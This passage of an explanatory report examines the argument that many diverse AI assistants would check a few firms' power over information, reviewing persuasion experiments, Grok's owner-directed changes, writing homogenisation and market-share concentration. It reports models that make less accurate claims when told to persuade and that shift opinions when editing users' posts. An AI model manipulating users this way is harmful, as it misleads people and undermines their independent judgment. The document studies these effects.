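# Cultural and linguistic diversity of AI assistants as a safeguard against concentrated power over information

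## The argument for many assistants

An AI assistant is a chatbot or agent, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that answers questions and does tasks for a user in ordinary language. Many people now ask assistants the questions they used to take to a search engine, a newspaper or a librarian, and a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, make the most widely used assistants. Several computer scientists and officials, and the Pope, see a danger in this, because whoever controls an assistant has some influence over what its users learn and believe. One proposed remedy is to have many assistants, from many makers, in many languages and with many sets of values, much as a free country has many newspapers.

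The best-known advocate of that remedy is Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He was chief AI scientist at Meta, which owns Facebook, and now chairs his own research company, AMI Labs. He made the case to the UN Security Council in December 2024 and again in a keynote at the UN's Open Source Week in New York in June 2026. Several steps in his argument depend on how companies build assistants, so that is explained first.

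### How developers build an assistant

Every assistant starts from a large language model, a neural network that its developers train to predict the next word in an immense collection of text, much of it from the internet. As LeCun explains in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann LeCun*, from March 2024, no system can predict that word exactly, so the network assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary (in practice, to fragments of words). To write, the program picks a word using these probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to improve its predictions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model,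 which can continue any text but has no consistent manner or rules of conduct. Current systems do worse in languages that are rare in their training data.

Developers then train the base model further to make it something people would want to talk to. They collect examples of good answers and train the model to imitate them. They also ask people to rate competing answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the first until it produces answers that raters would score highly. Many companies also write rules, such as what to refuse or how to handle a contested political question, and train the model to follow them. Much of an assistant's apparent character comes from this stage, and so from the people who rated the answers and wrote the rules.

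Besides the model, the finished product includes instructions that the company gives the model before every conversation, filters that block some questions and answers, and often a web search whose results are used in the reply. The company can change any of these in an afternoon without retraining the model.

The last decision is how to release the model. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, which makes the model closed-weight, or publish them, which makes it open-weight. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model, run it and fine-tune it, which means training it a little more on material of their choosing. Fine-tuning can cost far less than developing a model from scratch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system takes hundreds of millions of dollars. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly fine-tuned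 one of its models for about $10,000.

### The six premises

LeCun has made the argument in much the same words since early 2024. In January of that year he told TIME that people would give up search engines and ask their assistants instead, which would then supply their "entire information diet", and that the world needs diverse assistants "for the same reason we need a diverse press". The podcast two months later has the fullest early version. At the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024) he said that assistants must be "numerous and diverse" to represent the world's cultures and value systems. In early 2024 he warned about a few companies on the west coast of the United States; by January 2025, at the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology* session, he had added China. LeCun does not number the steps of his argument, but they are as follows, in order.

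1. Assistants are becoming the main route to information.
2. No assistant is unbiased.
3. A few firms make the assistants that most people use.
4. Those firms could therefore shape what most people learn.
5. A variety of assistants would prevent this, as a varied press does.
6. Such variety is attainable, chiefly through open models.

Premise 1 began as a forecast. By the keynote of June 2026 LeCun had moved it into the present tense: according to the United Nations transcript, he said that people with a question already ask an assistant and don't go to a primary source. He gave no figures. He also tends to say "all" or "entirely", which is more than he needs. If a large part of the public gets a large part of its information this way, and seldom checks it elsewhere, the later steps can still go through. (His standard illustration, a pair of smart glasses with an assistant inside, was a product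 of his employer at the time he started using it.)

LeCun's argument for premise 2 is better than the usual complaint about bad data. He made it on the podcast just after Google's Gemini had drawn ridicule for generating pictures of a black George Washington. Training text reflects the biases of the society that wrote it, he said, and attempts to correct for them offend other people, sometimes by getting history wrong. Better engineering would not settle the matter, because bias is "in the eye of the beholder" and people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. He exempts indisputable facts, so the premise covers opinion, emphasis and framing. It seems right, since somebody has to choose the texts, the raters and the rules, and no choice would seem neutral to everyone. But it doesn't establish how large the biases are or whether they differ between assistants. Ten assistants with nearly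 the same training text and similar raters could all lean the same way, in which case having ten would not help much.

Premise 3 is about which models people use, because plenty already exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes Switzerland's Apertus, South Korea's EXAONE, Canada's Command A and a model from the French company Mistral among its examples of language systems, alongside American and Chinese ones. In his keynote, LeCun called the models that other countries build good but not great, and added that "people will just use the best system that's around". If he is right, premise 5 is much weaker, because a hundred assistants could be available and only two of them in use. LeCun proposes that many countries pool their efforts in one open base model that could outperform the proprietary ones, so the variety he wants depends on that model becoming the best available.

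Premise 4 takes the argument from market position to power. LeCun is concerned with what the companies would be able to do, whatever their motives. He told the podcast that the French government would not accept three west-coast companies controlling its citizens' "digital diet", and that this would endanger democracy "regardless of how well-intentioned those companies are". The step doesn't follow from the first three premises alone. It also depends on two assumptions that LeCun takes for granted: that a company can steer its assistant's answers in a chosen direction, and that those answers influence the people who read them.

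Premise 5 is an analogy with the free press. On the podcast, LeCun said a free press matters because a democracy should not get all its information from a single source, and because knowledge grows when people disagree and argue it out, as scientists do. Having many independent owners of assistants would be enough to keep any one of them from controlling the information. But productive argument also requires people to encounter views they reject, and someone with a single assistant tuned to their own community may not. LeCun also drew a comparison with Wikipedia, telling TIME that no company on the west coast could have produced it and that it works because people everywhere contribute. Wikipedia is one shared reference work with many authors, whereas the press is many separate publications. His plan resembles both, with many fine-tuned assistants built on a common base model, though the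 shared base may limit how different the assistants can be.

The case for premise 6 depends on fine-tuning costing much less than pre-training. LeCun says that only a few companies can afford to train a good base model, but if some of the best are open, governments, companies and citizens' groups can each adapt one to their own purposes. He told the UN Security Council that two conditions must be met. Base models must be free and open source, and data centres around the world must train them jointly. The second condition has since led to Project Tapestry, an attempt at federated training, in which partners train one shared model while keeping their data local.

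LeCun's emphasis has shifted on this point, though the change is hard to notice because his wording has stayed steady. On the podcast in March 2024, he talked as though fine-tuning other people's open models would produce the variety by itself. By that December, he was asking the Security Council for joint training as well. The AI Alliance, the non-profit coalition that runs Tapestry with LeCun as its chief science advisor, wrote in April 2026 that open-weight models leave the core decisions about training data, objectives and evaluation with the institutions that made them. If the Alliance is right, fine-tuning alone is not enough, and premise 6 depends on a joint project that is only getting started.

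The argument also assumes that concentrated control of AI is more dangerous than misuse, though this is not one of the six numbered premises. LeCun directs the argument at people who would restrict open models because criminals or terrorists might misuse them, and he told the podcast that concentrated control is "a much bigger danger than everything else". A reader who is more worried about misuse could accept all six premises and still not want the most capable models released.

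### Who holds the view, and with what interests

LeCun made most of these statements while working for Meta, which stood to gain from them. At the Security Council he recommended the company's open Llama models by name, citing 650 million downloads since mid-2023 and 85,000 derived models. According to *LLM-pilled*, the French Tech Journal's report of a talk he gave in Paris in June 2026, he and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, had also argued vehemently at Meta's weekly meetings for the release of Llama 2 until Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, agreed. LeCun could not persuade Meta's leaders to take a major part in joint training, and after he left the company he helped to start Tapestry.

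He kept making the argument after leaving Meta, which is some evidence that he believes it. Meta has become much less open, which is more of a problem for premise 6, and according to the French Tech Journal the leading open models now come from Chinese laboratories. Anyone who planned in 2024 to build a national assistant on each new Llama model was relying on Meta's goodwill.

Others share parts of this view, and some of them have a commercial interest in it. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, told the French Tech Journal that building a model which generates content involves choosing biases and values, and that his company, unlike its American rivals, lets developers and users put in their own. Sergio Gago is the chief technology officer of Cloudera, which sells software to organisations that want to run AI on their own data. Speaking after LeCun on stage in New York, he asked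 the audience to imagine a world where every employer had to hire from the same four companies, whose staff had all grown up in one culture.

People with no AI product to sell agree more about the danger than about the remedy. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, spoke right after LeCun at the UN Security Council and also complained that a few very large corporations and select nations dominate AI. She asked for public investment and an international research institute. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy on technology, favours open models, but *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1* (Richardson, 2026) records his warning that openness is not enough without investment and skills. Pope Leo XIV comes close to premise 4. In a message reported in The Record's *Let communication be conducted by real human beings, not AI* (2026), he warned that a "handful of companies" could "subtly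 influence behaviour" and even rewrite history without people noticing. He called for responsibility, cooperation and education, and did not mention open models in the passages reported.

### Access, fit and dispersal of power

LeCun groups languages, cultures, values, political opinions and democracy together as things a few dominant assistants would threaten. His list includes at least three separate goods. *Access* means having an assistant that works in one's language. *Fit* means having an assistant whose answers suit one's culture. *Dispersal of power* means that no one controls everybody's assistant.

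Suppose a woman in a Senegalese village speaks only Wolof and wants to know how to divide her late father's land. If the whole country used one Californian company's assistant, and it answered in fluent Wolof but relied on American inheritance law, she would understand advice that didn't fit her case, and the country would still depend on a single company. If that company carefully tuned the assistant to Senegalese law and family custom but offered it only in French, the advice would fit but she couldn't use it. If fifty independent companies competed for Senegalese users, all in English and with American law in mind, power would be dispersed, but she still couldn't get advice that she understood and that fit her case.

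Evidence that assistants work badly in Wolof is a reason to improve their Wolof, but it does not by itself support premises 1 to 5, which are about dispersing power. The dominant company might make the improvement, and it would then gain users and become more dominant. A government could likewise achieve both access and fit while creating a monopoly, by giving its citizens one excellent assistant in their own language and banning the rest.

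LeCun's most affecting examples are nearly all about access. On the podcast he described a former colleague's start-up in Senegal that is building models in local languages to give medical information to people with hardly any doctors. He also described a project to make Llama 2 work in all 22 of India's official languages. In New York he talked about Indian farmers asking their glasses what disease is on the crop. These are good reasons to want open models that anyone can adapt, but they don't show that it is dangerous for one company to supply everybody. The French government's complaint is a better example of that danger, since the big American assistants already work well in French.

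## Informational power: how an assistant's maker can shape what users learn and believe

According to LeCun, the French government objects to three companies being able to decide what its citizens read. That is informational power, the ability to shape what many people learn, notice and believe by controlling a channel they depend on. A chatbot's maker has hardly any of this power if the chatbot is very persuasive but has only forty users, or if it has a billion users who check everything elsewhere.

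A company can have this power without using it. It can also use it deliberately, for example by having its engineers push answers towards the owner's politics. Or it can use it unintentionally, if the people who rate answers during training share an outlook that the model learns and passes on to millions of users. LeCun's argument requires only that companies have the power, so it rests on the two assumptions he takes for granted, that companies can steer the answers and that the answers influence readers.

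### How much people depend on assistants

Premise 1 is still far from true for news. The yearly report on news habits from the Reuters Institute (2026), a research centre at Oxford, draws on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. According to its chapter on assistants, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of people now use them for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and 1% call them their main source. By comparison, 54% get news from social media and video networks, 52% from television and 51% from news organisations' own sites and apps, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). Use of assistants is higher among the youngest adults, at 17%, and among people who follow the news most closely, who have plenty of other sources to compare an answer with.

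The survey only partly supports LeCun's claim that people no longer go to a primary source. In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from an assistant to the original story, against 19% for search engines. But only 9% of people in those markets use assistants for news, so the 4% amounts to nearly half of those users. Respondents may well overstate how often they click through.

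Records of what people actually do look worse. *Who Owns the Answer* (Dragomir 2026), a study of media pluralism and AI, cites a Pew Research Center analysis of 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults. About 18% of the searches produced an AI-written summary. People who saw a summary clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary, and clicked a link inside the summary in only 1%. Some of that gap may arise because summaries appear more often for simple questions, which need no further reading. Still, these people were searching Google and had not chosen to consult an assistant, so surveys that ask about "chatbots" probably miss much of this reliance.

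News is also a small part of what people want to know. The Reuters Institute found that weekly use of generative AI for any purpose rose from 18% to 34% across six countries between 2024 and 2025, and many of those users probably asked about things like a rash or a tenancy agreement. Premise 1 is therefore currently wrong for news and unsettled for everything else, though the trend favours LeCun. How quickly that trend continues may depend on trust. Only 20% of the public trusts news from assistants, compared with 44% of the people who use them.

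### Where a maker can intervene

A company can steer an assistant at several points, which differ widely in how precisely the company can control the effect and how much users could notice.

An assistant's maker first shapes it through the training text, which determines which events, languages and arguments the base model handles well and so produces most readily. Changing this text is a poor way to alter one particular answer, since the model would have to be retrained. The text is also nearly invisible to outsiders. Dragomir puts full training datasets and companies' internal tuning processes in his lowest class of observability, meaning that regulators would need legal powers to see them.

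Preference training and written rules change an assistant faster and more deeply. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released under the same name in August 2024 and March 2025, that differed only in this later training. When told to argue for a political position, the newer version moved people's opinions about 3.5 points further on a 100-point scale, but the share of its factual claims that were accurate was about 12.5 percentage points lower. A company can also tune for a political outlook directly, as the conservative social network Gab did with its assistant, Arya. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave Arya two political quizzes, and it scored at the far conservative end of both. Arya also answered 42.5% of the questions inconsistently when asked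 three times, and sometimes jumbled its letters, so this particular tuning was easy to spot.

The hidden instructions that precede every conversation are written in plain language. A change to them takes effect immediately for all users, who normally don't see it.

The choice of search sources determines what an assistant reads before it replies. Truth Search, the assistant on Donald Trump's network Truth Social, runs on the answer engine Perplexity. In Brookings' tests it cited only a handful of conservative outlets, often for articles that had little to do with the question, yet its answers came out left of centre on both quizzes. Restricting the sources had changed the citations far more than the opinions, presumably because the underlying model stayed the same. Users can inspect the citations, but they can't see which outlets are missing. Some are missing for reasons that aren't political.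 Dragomir notes that AI companies have signed paid licences with large publishers, while local, indigenous and non-English journalism is mostly outside these deals.

Interface defaults determine whether people encounter the assistant at all. Google decides which searches get a summary, and for some queries about breaking news it shows a row of news stories instead. Users can't easily see the page a different default would have produced, and most have no reason to wonder about it.

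### Grok and its owner

Elon Musk owns both the social network X and the assistant built into it, Grok. In July 2025 an X user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". According to Brookings, Musk apologised for the "idiotic" answer and promised to fix it in the morning. By the following day, a new version of Grok answered "sub-replacement fertility rates".

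Musk's changes to Grok are a very clear case of a maker deliberately using this power, and they affected more than a single answer. The New York Times asked the May and July versions of Grok a set of political questions and found that more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. Brookings also measured a rightward shift on one of its quizzes, but the other still classed Grok as an "establishment liberal". Musk could change a chosen answer overnight, but shifting Grok's whole political outlook was harder. Brookings thinks fine-tuning is the most likely cause of the shift, though an edit to Grok's hidden instructions could also explain it and would take less time.

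Brookings found no meaningful shift in the mainstream assistants it tested other than Grok, despite pressure from the Trump administration to make them more conservative. Musk also announced Grok's changes, which most owners don't do, so the case is easy to document but may be unrepresentative.

A later audit of Grok is harder to classify. X's "Explain this post" feature uses Grok to add context to a post. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the feature from the instructions that X publishes and ran it on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion. Grok wrote three claims per post in each of five runs, for a total of 1,170. For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, a majority of the claims were supportive and only 4% were opposed.

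The researchers then left out X's four guidelines one at a time. One of them tells Grok to offer "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" ("based" is internet slang for unapologetic). Without that line, neither the extra support for pro-life posts nor the extra opposition to pro-choice ones was statistically significant. The guideline doesn't mention abortion. It reads more like a general instruction to be contrarian that happened to tilt one debate, though someone at X may have foreseen the effect. The study used a small sample on a single topic, and another AI model judged the claims. Even so, one sentence was enough to tilt the answers, and outsiders could trace the tilt only because X chose to publish its instructions.

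### Slant that follows the maker

Premise 2 holds that no assistant is unbiased. LeCun argued for this without settling whether assistants from different makers lean in different directions. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) has the most direct evidence that they do. The researchers asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, using plain prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden", in whichever of the UN's six official languages each model supported. Such requests are much closer to what people do with assistants than a political quiz is. In a fresh conversation, the researchers then showed each description to the model that had written it and asked it to rate, on a five-point scale, how favourable the writer seemed towards the figure.

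The models' slant broadly matched the region they came from. American models working in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models working in Chinese did. The Chinese models gave higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Western models generally rated figures associated with equality and minority rights more favourably than models from Arab countries did. The same model's ratings also changed with the language of the question, so some of the slant probably comes from the text available in each language.

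Models from the same country also differed. Among the American models, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to progressive figures, while Grok tended to favour champions of national sovereignty. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic were closer to Grok than to Gemini. In China, Baidu's model was more supportive of official values than Alibaba's, which is aimed more at an international market.

The title goes a little further than the data. Buyl and colleagues did not measure what any creator believes, and they say that they could not identify the causes. Firms in one country share laws, customers and sources of text, and any of these could produce the pattern without the founders' opinions entering into it. Because each model graded its own descriptions, part of the difference may also lie in the grading. The models date from 2024. But premise 2 needs only that slants exist, and for premise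 5 it is encouraging that they vary with the maker. (How alike today's leading models are is a separate matter.)

### Whether the answers move people

A slanted answer gives an assistant's maker power only if it influences readers. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of this influence. The researchers asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant set up to argue one side. 500 independent judges confirmed that those people's posts leaned towards the assistant's view, and their answers to a survey afterwards did too.

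A larger test, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. According to its abstract, 2,582 people took part in two preregistered experiments. They wrote about public issues such as the death penalty, some with an assistant that offered biased completions of their sentences. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that the opinions of people who had the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those of people without it. This included people who had accepted none of its suggestions. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that warning people before or after they wrote made no difference.

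Warnings can work elsewhere. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people sorted images of tissue samples with help from a biased AI, and a warning reduced how much of its bias they took on. The warning probably helped because people could look for the right answer in the samples themselves, which they can't do with a question like the death penalty that has no right answer.

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest experiments, published in *Science* in December 2025. They had 76,977 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, which was instructed to persuade them of a set position. People rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The typical conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes, and the average condition moved opinions by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated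 that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive, and each extra checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points in people's views. Knowing who the person was added less than one point, although much of the worry about AI persuasion has been about messages that play on individual weaknesses. The instruction to concentrate on facts also made the models less reliable. For example, 62% of the claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate with that instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions.

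Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran a similar study on real elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* the same week. Each participant talked with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The abstract reports a larger effect on people's preferences than researchers usually find for video advertisements. The models had been instructed to be truthful, but they were less accurate when they argued for the right, as Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in a commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. So even a company that asked for honest advocacy on both sides could unintentionally mislead one side's voters more than the other's.

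Models have improved since. In June 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reported experiments in which AI was more persuasive than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions.

### From one reader to a whole public

In most of these studies a model makes an argument to one person. Assistants also edit what people write to each other, often without being asked for an opinion. Tsirtsis and colleagues gave nine models from five families posts and arguments on 13 contested topics, and asked them to draft or improve social media posts while keeping the writer's voice and meaning. All the models still shifted the opinions expressed, for instance towards gun control and against atheism. The views models gave when asked predicted these edits only roughly (the correlation was 0.41). The models expressed a favourable view of atheism but edited posts against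 it, so a test that asks models for their opinions would have missed that shift.

To see what such nudges might do to a society, the researchers adapted a standard model of how opinions spread. Each person *i* has an opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (for), and at every step it becomes

x_i(t+1) = λ_i · x_i(0) + (1 − λ_i) · Σ_j W_ij · f(x_j(t)).

Here x_i(0) is the person's starting opinion, λ_i is their stubbornness, and W_ij is the weight they give to person *j*. The function f is the assistant's edit, which turns *j*'s opinion into the one that others read. In the simplest case f(x) = m·x + (1 − m)·ν, so each post moves part of the way towards a point ν that the assistant treats as neutral. This has the same effect as giving everyone an extra friend whose opinion is always ν.

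Suppose that everyone is equally stubborn and that influence is balanced across the network. The long-run shift in average opinion is then the shift from a single round of editing multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)).

With light editing (for example, m = 0.9), the factor is about 4.7 if people are very pliable (λ = 0.1) and about 0.6 if they are stubborn (λ = 0.6), in which case the network dampens the bias. In simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, 60% of whom had their posts edited, the shift was as much as 8.9 times the single-round bias.

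That figure is the maximum over many simulated settings, not a measured change in human opinion. The simulations assume that adopters let the assistant edit everything they post. Nobody knows how stubborn real people are about abortion, though a high λ seems a safe guess on that topic. The result is best taken as a reason not to dismiss a bias just because it is small in each post. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) argues that AI help with messages can also leave networks less divided by opinion.

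### Homogenisation

An assistant can also change its users without pushing any opinion. If many people rely on the same assistant, their writing, and perhaps their thinking, may become more alike, which researchers call homogenisation. This is the clearest example of a company exerting power without intending to, since it gains nothing obvious when an Indian writer's description of a festival becomes bland.

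That example comes from *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), an experiment in which Indians and Americans wrote on cultural topics with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more Western in style. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a later study of AI and gender stereotypes, summarises the experiment as finding that these participants described their own festivals and foods in more generic or exoticised terms.

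Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, measured the loss of words and phrases that mark a regional English. They collected 1,490 texts in Indian, Singaporean, Nigerian and American English and had five small open-weight models rewrite them. "Kindly do the needful and revert back at the earliest" became a request to complete the task and respond promptly. When the prompt asked for more professional and grammatical text, the models removed 53% of the regional markers. The loss was highest for politeness markers such as "kindly" or "respected sir", at 71.5%. The paper's headline figure is an average loss of only 10%, but that average seems to include the many texts that had no regional markers.

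Asking the models to preserve the writer's cultural voice cut the average loss by 29%, so users can easily avoid some of the damage if they think to ask. The models also differed widely. Mistral's model lost the most markers and Alibaba's Qwen lost the fewest, though Qwen also changed the original meaning the most. The study involved no users, and it leaves open whether the big commercial assistants behave the same way.

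*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews the wider evidence and proposes a mechanism for the effect. A model that predicts the next word favours common continuations over rare ones, and preference training narrows the range further. People who read the output start to write more like it, and their writing may become training text for later models. The review cites studies in which writing on Reddit and in scientific papers has become less varied since assistants arrived. This evidence on style is fairly strong, but it doesn't establish that people also reason more alike. For that claim, the review relies more on analogy and on how models behave.

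The loop does not have to end in uniformity. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which each writer's style settles at a mixture of their own preferred style and the assistant's, weighted by how much they gain from conforming. If only conforming matters, everyone ends up with the assistant's style. If people also care about their own voice, or if each has an assistant that adapts to them, differences survive. But writers tend to conform more than is good for everyone, because each ignores what their distinctiveness is worth to others. A single company could also supply all the personalised assistants, which would preserve variety of style without reducing the company's informational power.

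### How much of premise 4 survives

Sceptics have good reasons to think these effects are smaller than they look. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailoring a message to the reader nor making it interactive was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues, with a far larger sample, broadly agree about tailoring but found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message. However, their participants had agreed to take part, and Nature Asia reports that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. It is unclear how many people would sit through nine minutes of dense political argument in everyday life.

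The effects also fade. A month after talking with GPT-4o, people in the British study retained between 36% and 42% of the change. That would be impressive for a single advertisement, but a company that wanted to hold opinion in place would have to keep persuading people, and an assistant they consult every day is well suited to that.

Stafford (2025) argues in *Language models are persuasive* that the models' persuasiveness is a good thing, because if facts are what change people's minds, this is how argument ought to work. The argument has some merit, and persuasion doesn't appear to depend on false claims, since a model that Hackenburg and colleagues told to make things up was no more persuasive. But an assistant's maker can still mislead users with true statements by choosing which ones the assistant mentions. For example, a reader might get twenty-five accurate facts in favour of a policy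 and none against it, and correcting false beliefs would not help because the reader has none.

People also resist persuasion when they notice a slant. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions and was less persuasive to those who believed it was politically biased. This resistance limits how much an owner like Musk can sway users when he announces his corrections, but it offers little protection against a bias that users mistake for balance, as most did in the autocomplete experiments.

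A modest version of Premise 4 therefore holds. A company can steer its assistant, though clumsily, and an assistant that sets out to persuade moves opinions by several points in a conversation. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show how much an everyday assistant shifts the opinions of people who use it for years. Some of the rhetoric describes this influence as "controlling" a country's beliefs, which goes well beyond the evidence.

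Their audience sets the big companies apart, not their models' persuasive skill. Hackenburg and colleagues took an open-weight Llama model small enough for a laptop and had a second model pick its most persuasive replies. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A political party or a foreign government could do the same, but it would lack an audience of people who come back every day for help with something else and aren't expecting an argument. With such an audience, even a small shift can matter. Naaman gave Science News the example of an American presidential election, where "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania".

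## Concentration: how many independent assistants there are

A small bias in an assistant matters when its audience is large, and two companies have most of the audience. In October 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT received 56.6% of visits to the websites of seven leading assistants, and Google's Gemini received 24.7%. Anthropic's Claude received 11.7%, while DeepSeek, Grok, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot split the remaining 7%. These figures are estimates by the web-traffic firm Similarweb, summarized in *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) by the marketing agency Momentic.

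ChatGPT comes first whether use is measured by survey, web visits or app market share, but the order below it varies a good deal. In Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026), a survey from February, 17% of American adults said they ever used Copilot and 6% said they ever used Claude. In October, however, Copilot had only 1.1% of American web visits and Claude had 14.8%, partly because people use Copilot inside Windows and Office and Claude has grown since the survey. Grok had 3.5% of web visits in January but 15.2% of the app market, by a count that Fortune (2026) reported. Time spent is no more evenly spread. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026) found that ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek took nearly 90% of the time people spent in assistant apps early in the year.

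The same two products lead in countries with very different languages. The table shows shares of web visits among the seven assistants in Similarweb's data for September 2026.

| Country | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 64.1% | 20.2% | 11.7% | 1.1% |
| Brazil | 65.1% | 26.3% | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| Japan | 55.6% | 35.5% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| Indonesia | 49.4% | 34.8% | 11.0% | 2.2% |
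| France | 62.5% | 21.4% | 12.0% | 0.9% |
| Italy | 43.5% | 44.8% | 7.8% | 1.2% |
| Turkey | 48.4% | 43.0% | 5.8% | 1.0% |

Similarweb's seven leave out the products that lead in China and Russia. In China, ByteDance's Doubao had 419 million monthly users in September, more than Alibaba's Qwen (158 million) and DeepSeek (123 million) combined, according to figures from the research firm QuestMobile reported by 杨 (2026) in *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告*. Doubao had 382 million users in May, according to QuestMobile figures in TechNode's *QuestMobile* (2026), and its lead has grown since then as both rivals have shrunk. In Russia, 48% of people over 12 used Alisa AI, from the search company Yandex, during September, compared with 11% for DeepSeek and 5% for the Russian assistant GigaChat, according to Sostav's *Аудитория нейросетей в России выросла более чем в два раза* (2026).

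South Korea also has its own assistants, but far fewer people use them than ChatGPT. Financial News (2026) reported that the ChatGPT app had 23.45 million monthly users there in April, compared with 1.25 million for the local assistant A. and 930,000 for Wrtn, which is also local. LeCun would predict this, since he thinks people simply use the best system available.

So premise 3 holds almost everywhere, but the few firms differ from place to place. Having a domestic leader doesn't make a market less concentrated. A Russian who relies on Alisa, for example, depends on Yandex instead of a Californian company.

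### Measuring concentration

Economists and competition authorities often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. To calculate it, one squares each firm's percentage share and adds up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. If *n* firms have equal shares, each has 100/*n* per cent and the index is 10,000/*n*. Dividing 10,000 by any market's index therefore gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index. Squaring the shares gives large firms most of the weight, so a dozen tiny firms hardly change the result.

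Suppose that five assistants have 60%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 5% of a market. The index is 3,600 + 400 + 100 + 25 + 25 = 4,150, which is equivalent to about 2.4 equal competitors. If the assistants with 20% and 10% run on the same base model and are counted as one, their combined share is 30% and the index rises to 3,600 + 900 + 25 + 25 = 4,550, or about 2.2 equal competitors. Counting brands overstates the number of independent sources of answers because market shares are unequal and some brands use the same model.

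Based on Similarweb's worldwide shares for October, the index is about 3,970, equivalent to 2.5 equal-sized competitors. In India it is about 4,660, equivalent to 2.1. Including Doubao and Alisa would lower the worldwide index but would not give someone in Mumbai more choice, so the national figures are a better guide to the choice people actually have.

### Several brands on one model

Some of the seven are already less independent than they look. Copilot sends users' questions to OpenAI's models as well as Microsoft's own, and Perplexity uses other companies' models, as Momentic notes. The Korean assistant Wrtn offered OpenAI's GPT-5 free in 2025 and, according to Asia Business Daily's *ChatGPT Users Surpass 20 Million*, overtook ChatGPT among people in their twenties. Someone who switched from ChatGPT to Wrtn could still be getting answers from an OpenAI model.

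The correction is small in the worldwide figures because Copilot and Perplexity have so few web visits. Even crediting all of those visits to OpenAI, which overcorrects, lowers the number of equal competitors only from 2.5 to 2.4. The overlap is probably larger among chatbots that businesses build for their own customers. Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026) reports that on Yandex's cloud platform, where companies choose which model to run, Yandex's own models processed 54% of the text in the first half of 2026. Qwen processed 21.2%, DeepSeek 13.5% and an open-weight OpenAI model 7.5%. Someone who writes to a Russian shop's chatbot may well be getting answers from a Chinese model without knowing it.

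How much a shared model matters depends on who can change it. A company that rents a model over the internet is exposed to any change its supplier makes, even overnight. A company that has downloaded an open-weight model is safe from later changes, though it still inherits the original developer's training choices. The index fits neither case well because it must count two products that share a model as either one competitor or two. In the invented market above, the true figure would lie between 2.2 and 2.4.

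### Different models with similar answers

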